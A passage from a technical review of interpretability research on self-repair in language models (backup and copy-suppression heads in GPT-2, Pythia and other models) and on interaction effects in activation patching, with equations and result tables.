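The evidence for the second row comes from the model's weights. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' output matrices by the later heads' query-key matrices and compared the results for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, its output tends to turn the backup heads' attention away from that name. Removing that output lets the attention return, so a backup head doesn't need to detect that anything is missing.

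It is less clear which part of the name movers' output restrains the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues took the change caused by removing the name movers, deleted the part along Mary's unembedding direction, and fed the rest into the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded about as much as before. So the restraining signal lies mostly in other directions, perhaps because it indicates that some head has already copied a name, regardless of which one. This would fit the "task done" signal that Rushing and Nanda proposed.

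The same head can suppress less in one experiment and compensate for a removed head in another. Head 11.10 subtracts less when the name movers are missing. But if a researcher removes head 10.7, the copied word stays in the model's prediction and 11.10 suppresses it more.

A head that opposes another doesn't always compensate when the other is removed. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppression heads that work in parallel with the copying heads. Because they don't receive the copying heads' output, removing a copying head can't weaken their suppression.

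### Accounting for the whole loss

Gupta and colleagues extended the measurement to all components. They worked with retrieval heads, which find the right name in an IOI sentence and raise its logit, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. After damaging some of these heads, they split the result into five quantities:

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. If the researcher sets their outputs to zero, it equals the sum of their projection scores.
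- $R$ is the suppression release, meaning how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before.
- $B$ is the backup response, the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation, since the other terms use the scale from the intact run.
- $H$ is the output harm, the fall in the logit difference.

The equation is true by construction, apart from small numerical errors, and is useful for showing where the repair comes from. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) gave these figures.

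| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Suppression release, $R$ | 0.32 |
| Backup response, $B$ | 0.51 |
| Normalisation, $N$ | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

The logit difference therefore fell by 0.97 less than the ten heads' scores implied. In the intact model, the copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in total, so they lost more than three quarters of this effect and had little left to lose. As Gupta and colleagues removed more heads, the backup response became dominant, and from twenty heads onward it was at least twice as large as the suppression release.

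But $R$ captures only the relaxation of the identified heads. $B$ includes every MLP neuron that had been erasing the answer and now erases it less, and every opposing head that didn't meet the criteria for copy suppression. Some of $B$ may therefore be relaxation too, so the 0.51 doesn't measure how much other components stepped in.

### Larger models repaired less

The same group compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough retrieval heads from each model to cause a deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between measurements where necessary. Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. Pythia-12B still had a deficit of about 0.38 logits after repair.

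Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference. In the 12B model they subtract 0.2, or about 5%. At the 0.5-logit deficit, reduced suppression made up for 73% of the loss in the smallest model and little more than 10% in the largest.

They repeated the comparison on new prompts with a larger deficit. The last column below is the total repair divided by the deficit.

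| Model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalisation $N$ | Harm $H$ | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

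The 1B and 1.4B models released essentially no suppression and still repaired the whole loss through other components, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that small models have more suppression to release. The decline isn't gradual either, since most of it happens between 1.4B and 2.8B. With one training run at each size, it's hard to know how much of the pattern is due to size and how much to the particular models.

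A small net response can also hide large individual ones. Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive backup heads at their intact outputs to stop them from compensating. In the 12B model, this added 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of all the attention heads outside the copy-suppression group had been only 0.07. So the 12B model's backup heads do protect the answer, but changes elsewhere may cancel much of their help. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this.

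In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied at least 90% of the positive attention response. Holding it fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm, even though the heads' net response had been 1.11. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised the harm to 0.82, about the whole deficit. The copy-suppression heads seem to have compensated when the backup head couldn't respond. A component's share of the repair is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen without that component.

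#### Why smaller models might suppress more

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first overshoot. They used the logit lens to read the logit difference between the right name and the other name after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average difference rose above its final value and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it peaked at the output. Smaller models may need later suppression to correct this excess. In the four models with usable training checkpoints, suppression and overshoot broadly developed together during training. However, the overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of the whole vocabulary, so it may partly reflect the choice of measure.

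*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training when models do worse than chance at choosing between names. The suppressing head it studied was only weakly active when performance was lowest and became strong around the time performance recovered, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct earlier copying. This head lowered the logit of the repeated name, which was the wrong answer. Replacing the head's output with an average cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13 in the 160M model, so a suppressing head can be one of the main reasons a model gets the answer right.

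Training on a task may also change the amount of self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning on IOI sentences increased the self-repair of head 9.9 roughly linearly until an abrupt change. The researchers suspect that the model gained backup name movers, but they haven't confirmed it.

#### Other models and other damage

In OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, the loss left after suppression release also grew with size. At 6.7 billion parameters, this loss slightly exceeded the original deficit because the copy-suppression heads opposed the answer more than before. The comparison excludes other sources of repair, and both the smallest and the largest OPT models still repaired a substantial amount. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppression release, backup and normalisation again accounted for the repair, but testing the effect of size would require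 more than one model.

Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them. They quantised ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, storing their weights with only 4 bits each and using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. These heads were still running, so repair can't be just an artefact of deleting heads.

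With better settings, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, and from 0.41 in the smallest OPT model to 0.98 in the largest. The 410M figure is surprising because the same model repaired all of the loss when researchers removed heads, but less than half when they quantised them. The amount of repair seems to depend on the type of damage as well as its size.

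### Which components react to the missing output?

To find out what the later heads were responding to, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it.

The copy-suppression heads subtracted less after the cut, as expected if they read the retrieval heads' output directly and write in the opposite direction. The backup heads contributed more after a full ablation, but after the cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly, so something else that changes in a full ablation must trigger them.

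This result is in tension with the account of backup heads in GPT-2 small. If the name movers' output directly turns the backup heads' attention away from "Mary", cutting that path should be enough to make the backup heads respond. But the two results come from different models, and the GPT-2 evidence comes from multiplying weights, which can show that an influence is possible but not how large it is on real prompts. Cutting the path in GPT-2 small would help check the account.

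### Why estimates of normalisation's share differ

Estimates of how much repair comes from the final normalisation range from almost nothing to about a third.

| Study | Intervention | Normalisation's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Removing one head, on tokens where its score is highest | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Zeroing ten heads on IOI | About 14% of the total repair |
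| Gupta and colleagues, Pythia | Zeroing or weakening heads on IOI | 1% to 15% of the deficit |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping neurons' activations between true and false statements | At most 4.5% of a later neuron's response |

These figures are percentages of different things, so they don't contradict one another. They also depend on which output the researcher measures, because normalisation multiplies that output. If a removal shrinks the final stream so that normalisation scales everything else up by 3%, a logit of 10 gains 0.3, but a logit difference of 4 gains only 0.12. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the right token, while Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two names, which is about 4 in the Pythia models. Normalisation's share should therefore be larger when the output is a single token's logit. Deletions also usually shrink the stream,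 but the swaps that produced the 4.5% figure may not.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues hold that the compensating components were already responding before anything was removed. They tested this by varying the signal gradually. A single deletion can't test it because it compares only two states.

Their prompts ask whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), they found that one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carry slightly more than half of the model's verdict.

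Suppose that a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$. If the experimenter sets the neuron to $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the activation it had on the paired statement. For example, if the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, a dose of −1 changes it to 1 on the true statement and 3 on the false one.

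| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation goes further than a full swap on the true statement, and on the false statement it doubles the original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is better on average, but for some pairs in the data it still produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Two studies that remove the same component can therefore measure responses to quite different changes.

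For each later unit $r$ (usually a single MLP neuron), Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution $E_r$ to the verdict at each dose. They did this by setting the unit to the value it would have had on the partner statement and letting the rest of the model run, so $E_r$ includes indirect effects. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

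The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit's support for the verdict rises as the core's signal falls, and the paper calls the unit a counterweight. If the slope is positive, the paper calls it a relay.

The graded doses can distinguish cases that look the same in a deletion experiment. These three invented components all gain 0.4 as the dose falls from 1 to 0.

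| Component | Dose 1 (intact) | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent that relaxes | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Backup that the core restrains | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Backup that switches on below a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against sudden thresholds in these units. But a curve through the same three points predicted the new doses better than the line did, so the response is smooth but only roughly straight. It levels off beyond a dose of −1.

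One neuron in Gemma 2 subtracted 1.42 from the verdict on true statements in the intact model and added 0.47 after a full swap. The sign can flip without any change in the neuron's behaviour, because once the core signals "false", opposing the core means supporting "true". Patrawala and colleagues saw a similarly graded response between whole layers.

#### Prediction from weights, and the limits of the test

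Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of a unit's slope without running the model, by comparing the direction the core writes in with the directions each later unit reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay or give the slope's value. It also tracks the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope.

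The researchers chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they say the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. They also studied only one kind of question, at one position in the prompt. The straight-line rule may hold widely, but we can't tell from these results what fraction of all self-repair it covers.

### The same test on the IOI heads

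The IOI circuit is a fairer test because other researchers had already chosen its heads. Ahmad and colleagues treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped their outputs between sentences with the two names exchanged. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, which can respond to the swap, seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. Only head 11.10 had a clearly curved response. It seems to respond to the core largely through 10.7, because its response became almost straight when the researchers moved 10.7 along with the core. The slopes for the other two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, were too close to zero to distinguish from no response.

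The result for 10.6 is puzzling because this backup head's contribution roughly tripled in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. One possible reason is that a swap leaves part of the name movers' signal in place. At every dose, their output still indicates that a name has been copied, and only the identity of the name changes, whereas deletion removes both pieces of information. If backup heads respond mainly to the fact that a name has been copied, as the results of McDougall and colleagues suggest, a swap would hardly affect them.

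This explanation is tentative. With a different choice of reference values, the one used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

### Is it all one mechanism?

The two 2026 papers agree that copy-suppression heads oppose the answer in the intact model, respond directly to the heads that supply it, and subtract less when those heads are damaged. They disagree about the rest of the compensation. Gupta and colleagues attribute more of the repair in GPT-2 XL to the backup response than to suppression release, while Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation in general as the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

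Part of the disagreement comes from the word "counterweight". It refers to the slope of a unit's response, and a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the answer. One neuron in Mistral has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. The fitted line puts its contribution at 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues count this neuron as a counterweight, but most researchers would call it a backup, since it contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens. All seven IOI heads are counterweights, so they compensate gradually, but they weren't necessarily all opposing the answer.

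Direct "standing opposition" fits the copy-suppression heads but not the backup heads in Pythia, which barely responded to the cut in the path-cut experiment. Indirect opposition is still possible, because the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured include responses that pass through other components, as head 11.10 responds through head 10.7. A backup head might likewise be responding to an intermediate component that was reacting to the retrieval heads all along.

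Ahmad and colleagues say a component would count against their view if it had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They haven't ruled out such components. A direct test would be to scale down the name movers' entire output, not just the difference between the two names, in small steps and measure each backup head's contribution at every step. If the contribution rose steadily from the first step, the connection was already there. If it stayed flat and then jumped, the head would be a backup in the stronger sense.

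## How much does one head's effect depend on the others?

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 adds an average of 2.6 to the logit difference in one setting and 0.3 in another, over the same 1,000 pairs of prompts. Only the prompt that the rest of the model runs on changes between the settings. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this gap an interaction effect, meaning the part of a head's effect that depends on the state of the other components. Self-repair is one source of interaction. Another is the chain of heads in the IOI circuit, where an early head matters only because later heads use what it writes.

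### Four runs of the model

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, such as the standard sentence about Mary and John, and a contrasting one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mostly used contrasting prompts that kept the template but had three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The measure is always Mary's logit minus John's. The head's output and the input to the rest of the model can each come from either prompt, so there are four possible runs.

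| | Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Rest of the model on the contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output from the clean prompt | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Head's output from the contrasting prompt | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

The left column shows how much the answer loses when one head goes wrong in an otherwise clean run. This is the natural indirect effect (NIE), and researchers call the procedure noising. The right column shows how much the answer gains when one clean output goes into a run on the contrasting prompt. This is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the procedure is called denoising. The interaction is the difference between the two:

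$$\text{NIE} = Y_{11}-Y_{01}, \qquad \text{PIE} = Y_{10}-Y_{00},$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE}-\text{PIE} = Y_{11}-Y_{01}-Y_{10}+Y_{00}.$$

By definition, NIE = PIE + INT. For head 9.9, this is 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. Noising, the usual way to measure a head's importance, gives a result that includes an interaction.

"Indirect" means something different here than in earlier sections. It refers to the prompt's effect on the answer through the head, which includes both the head's direct effect and its effect through later components. In the earlier terms, the NIE is the head's total effect on the clean prompt, counted as a loss.

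The names also vary between authors. The quantity called PIE here is the one Judea Pearl originally named the natural indirect effect, according to *Slaying the Hydra*, a follow-up paper by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026). Statisticians often call the other quantity the total indirect effect.

An effect can consist entirely of interaction. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives the example of clownfish, which are all born male. When one male in a group turns female, the group can have offspring. Neither the female nor the males could have offspring alone, so the whole effect comes from the combination.

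*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes similar cases with logic gates. Suppose a head and the rest of the model each supply a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one.

| How later layers combine the signals | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{00}$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
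| Need both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Need either (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Noising misses the head in the OR case and denoising misses it in the AND case, so Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two procedures as mirror images. Roughly, noising tests whether a head is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

### Why a projection score has no interaction term

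The projection score is linear. If $g$ is the answer's direction with the final scale frozen, changing a head's output from $h'$ to $h$ directly adds $g\cdot(h-h')$ to the logit difference. It adds the same amount whether the rest of the final stream is $r$ or $r'$:

$$\big[g\cdot(r+h)-g\cdot(r+h')\big]-\big[g\cdot(r'+h)-g\cdot(r'+h')\big]=0 .$$

The score still depends on the other heads through $h$, because earlier heads influence what this head writes. If the scale can vary, even the effect of a head in the last layer depends somewhat on the other heads.

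After a head is patched, the later layers recompute, and their response to the head depends on what else is in the residual stream. A single noising experiment measures the sum of the head's pure indirect effect (PIE) and its interaction with the rest of the stream, and separating the two requires the other two runs. Those runs don't exist for zero or mean ablation, because no contrasting prompt produces a vector of zeros or an average. The original IOI knockouts used mean ablation, so they have no defined PIE or interaction.

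### Curvature

How large is the interaction likely to be? Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts. Let $\delta_B$ be the change in everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the head, which is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z\in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert .$$

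$\Psi$ maps the stream at that point to the logit difference. The four runs put the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram $P$, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ averaged over $P$. These second derivatives measure how the effect of a small change in the head's output shifts as the rest of the stream moves. The formula follows from writing the NIE and the PIE as integrals of the first derivative of $\Psi$ along two opposite sides of $P$, which makes their difference an integral of the second derivative over $P$.

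The interaction is zero if the difference between the prompts leaves either the head's output or everything else unchanged. It's also zero if the later network is affine (a linear function plus a constant) between the four states, though it's enough that the effect of making both changes together equals the sum of their separate effects.

A small example shows why the interaction matters less when the prompts are similar. Suppose the later layers multiply a signal from the head by a signal from the rest of the model, and both signals are 1 on the contrasting prompt and $1+\delta$ on the clean one. The PIE is then $\delta$ and the interaction is $\delta^2$. They are equal when $\delta = 1$, but the interaction is a tenth of the PIE when $\delta = 0.1$.

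Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how the interaction depends on distance by gradually moving the patched output of six GPT-2 small heads from its clean value to its contrasting value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The bound is hard to use because nobody knows the largest curvature of a real network over the parallelogram. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives part of what is needed, a formula for the upper limit on how strongly an attention head's output can respond to a change in one key or value token. The limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But Khemais hasn't chained it through several layers and expects the result to be loose if someone does. For now, the practical way to find the interaction is to do the four runs.

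### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by average NIE and again by average PIE, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | How the contrasting prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
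| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose an ending above 73.

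Agreement broadly follows the similarity of the prompts, as the curvature formula predicts. The gender-bias result fits less well, since that contrast also changes just one word. The choice of statistic may be part of the reason. Most heads have almost no effect on any one task, so tiny interactions can reorder them. Larger models have more such heads, which could also lower their correlations. A correlation of 0.10 therefore doesn't show that the top heads differ completely, but in GPT-2 small, the figures for individual heads show that the top of the ranking does change a lot.

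Choosing very similar prompts just to make the two measures agree would be a mistake, because the NIE can then miss part of the circuit. When the two names trade places, the contrasting prompt still repeats a name in the same way, so the heads that detect the repetition write much the same thing on both prompts, and patching them changes little. The interaction nearly disappears under this contrast, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

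Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. They suggest using narrow contrasts to explore and a wide range of contrasts to check a finished hypothesis.

### Compiled models hide the problem

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a small program into model weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 of these models and found essentially none in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

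Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up. A method that scores components one at a time can do very well on such models even if it can't handle backup heads or chains of dependence.

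Compiled circuits were also unusually tidy in other tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether each of six published circuits matches the full model, whether removing it removes the ability, and whether it is free of unnecessary connections. Both compiled (Tracr) circuits passed all three tests, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none.

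### What the sign shows

In the IOI circuit, heads with the same function tend to have interactions of the same sign. Head ranks in the table run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful). Mismatches in the last digit are due to rounding.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
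| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

All three name movers have negative interactions, so their output helps the answer less when the rest of the model is also on the clean prompt. Self-repair would produce this, because head 10.7 subtracts less when a name mover fails in a clean run. On the contrasting prompt, head 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to, so the name mover's output is probably offset much less at the logits. Head 9.6 is the extreme case, because replacing its output in a clean run improves the answer even though its direct contribution favours the right name.

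The heads early in the chain have positive interactions and almost no pure effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the contrasting prompt has no repeated name, so heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. Another reason is that the name movers in that run can copy only the names in that prompt, such as Alice and Bob, so even steering their attention perfectly would have little effect on the score for Mary over John.

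The negative name movers have a negative pure effect, so a positive interaction means they do less harm. Head 10.7, for example, harms the answer by 1.6 on the contrasting prompt but only by 1.2 on the clean one. One likely cause is that head 11.10 suppresses copied words more when 10.7 is missing, so removing 10.7 from a clean run improves the answer less than it otherwise would.

We therefore can't identify a head's role from the sign of the interaction alone; we also need the pure effect. These values are also averages, and the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its average.

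### Why neither ranking is right

Keeping only the 26 heads with the highest NIE would retain all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, but would drop name mover 9.6, which ranks third from last overall. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also fall, from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by NIE. Ranking by absolute size would include head 9.6 but record it as harmful.

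The 26 heads with the highest PIEs include the name movers, in the first three places, but exclude eight of the nine early heads. Without those eight heads, the name movers would have no information about which name to copy.

The logic gates predict these failures, since backups act like an OR gate and the chain acts like an AND gate. Repeating the search doesn't help if its procedure is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a greedy denoising search, which discards each component that seems not to matter before testing the next, finds at most one of the two inputs to an AND gate.

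*Slaying the Hydra* shows the same problem for groups of heads. The name movers as a group have an NIE of 0.14, and the backup name movers have an NIE of 0.74. When the researchers held samples of later components at their clean outputs, so that those components couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Holding every later component fixed would leave only the direct effect.

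Ranking heads by NIE still works fairly well. The same paper compared methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each ranking by how much of the ability disappeared when the top few heads were patched together, with scores near 1 being best. Ranking heads individually by signed NIE averaged 0.64. The paper's own method, which learns from sets of heads, scored 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with settings tuned to each task. Ranking by absolute NIE scored only 0.56, so ignoring the sign lowered the score more than ignoring the interactions did. But this test favors heads whose removal does damage, which is close to what the NIE measures, so a high score is only weak evidence that the ranking describes each head's job correctly.

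### From single heads to groups

When a researcher patches two components together, the loss needn't equal the sum of the separate losses. The difference is the cross-interaction:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B).$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this kind of dependence between early MLP layers in the Greater-Than circuit. Ablating MLP layer 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 alone reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer matters more when the other is ablated, so their functions seem to overlap.

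For a larger group $\mathcal C$, there is a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components:

$$\text{loss}(\mathcal C) = \sum_{M\in\mathcal C}\text{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M\in\mathcal C}\text{INT}(M) + \sum_{\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal C,\ |\mathcal T|\ge 2}\text{xINT}(\mathcal T).$$

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure the terms one by one, but subtraction gives their total. The heads' pure effects add up to 3.51 and their individual interactions to 2.15, for a sum of 5.66. Patching all 26 heads together has an effect of 4.75, so the cross-interactions inside the circuit total −0.91.

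### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

A stranger result appears when the remaining heads of GPT-2 small are patched too.

| Heads patched with outputs from the contrasting prompt | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The losses from replacing the circuit and the other heads separately add up to 6.19, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5.

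The other 118 heads help the answer by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but harm it by about 1.08 when the circuit is removed. This change in their effect is the cross-interaction.

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. If the prompts here are similar, replacing every head leaves the difference near zero, because no head still carries information about Mary or John. Replacing only the circuit takes the difference well below zero, so the remaining heads must favour "John". They may do so because "John" occurs twice, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test why.

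Shi and colleagues had seen the same reversal when they removed connections instead of heads, in both the IOI and the Greater-Than circuits. It appeared when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it. The cross-interaction explains how the reversal can happen, but its size depends on the model, the set of prompts and the kind of replacement.

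The usual test of a circuit has the same weakness. Researchers patch everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains, so the result is the NIE of all the other heads at once, including every interaction. Here the gap between the full model and the circuit is 1.44. Wang and colleagues reported 0.46 for the same circuit, but they patched in averages instead of outputs from single prompts.

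### Interactions between particular heads

Cross-interactions between heads can distinguish relationships that a single head's interaction can't. The four S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the nine heads that come before them in the chain, and every pair has a negative cross-interaction, which means that once one link in the chain is broken, breaking another has less effect. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

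All eight pairs involving the two negative name movers are positive. Removing head 8.6 reduces the harm done by head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62, probably because head 10.7 then has less name-mover output to suppress. With all three name movers removed, patching head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so the head now helps the answer instead of harming it.

The backup heads are less uniform, since some have a larger effect once the name movers are removed and others don't, regardless of the sign of their own interaction.

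### Evidence from larger models

Heads also interact in models other than GPT-2, although the evidence there is less detailed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing the heads that look like name movers from a Pythia model improved its IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points, and concludes that these heads accompany the behaviour without causing it. The improvement alone doesn't show this, because head 9.6 in GPT-2 small also looks harmful by the same test. In the same Pythia model, removing two groups of late heads together made the model rank the wrong name above the right one, though neither group was the most important when tested separately.

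Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and trained the gates so that the model predicted the right text. A slight extra pressure pushed unneeded gates open in one version and closed in another. A head counts as facilitating if its gate stays mostly open under pressure to close. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. In Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about syntax, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%.

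Many different sets of heads can apparently do the syntax task, and whether a particular head is needed depends on which others are active. The percentages don't show how much any head's effect changes, because a small difference can decide which of two interchangeable heads training keeps.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) directly estimated interactions between heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It switched off many different combinations of heads in three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the network, and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. It then fitted a function that separates the heads' individual effects from their interactions. Interactions made up a larger share of the fitted effects in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Deleting heads chosen with this function preserved more accuracy than deleting heads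 chosen with a purely additive one.

Heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs, so their effects can interact only in later layers or in the final step from logits to an answer. Measuring accuracy probably adds some interaction because each answer counts as either right or wrong. Deleting either of two heads may lower the right answer's logit too little to change the answer, while deleting both changes it, even if their effects on the logits simply add up.

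## How can a head that does nothing in the intact model be found?

A backup head may add nothing to the answer until another head fails, so measuring the backup by itself in the intact model can miss it. A researcher usually has to remove the other head first to find the backup.

### Dormant backups and active duplicates

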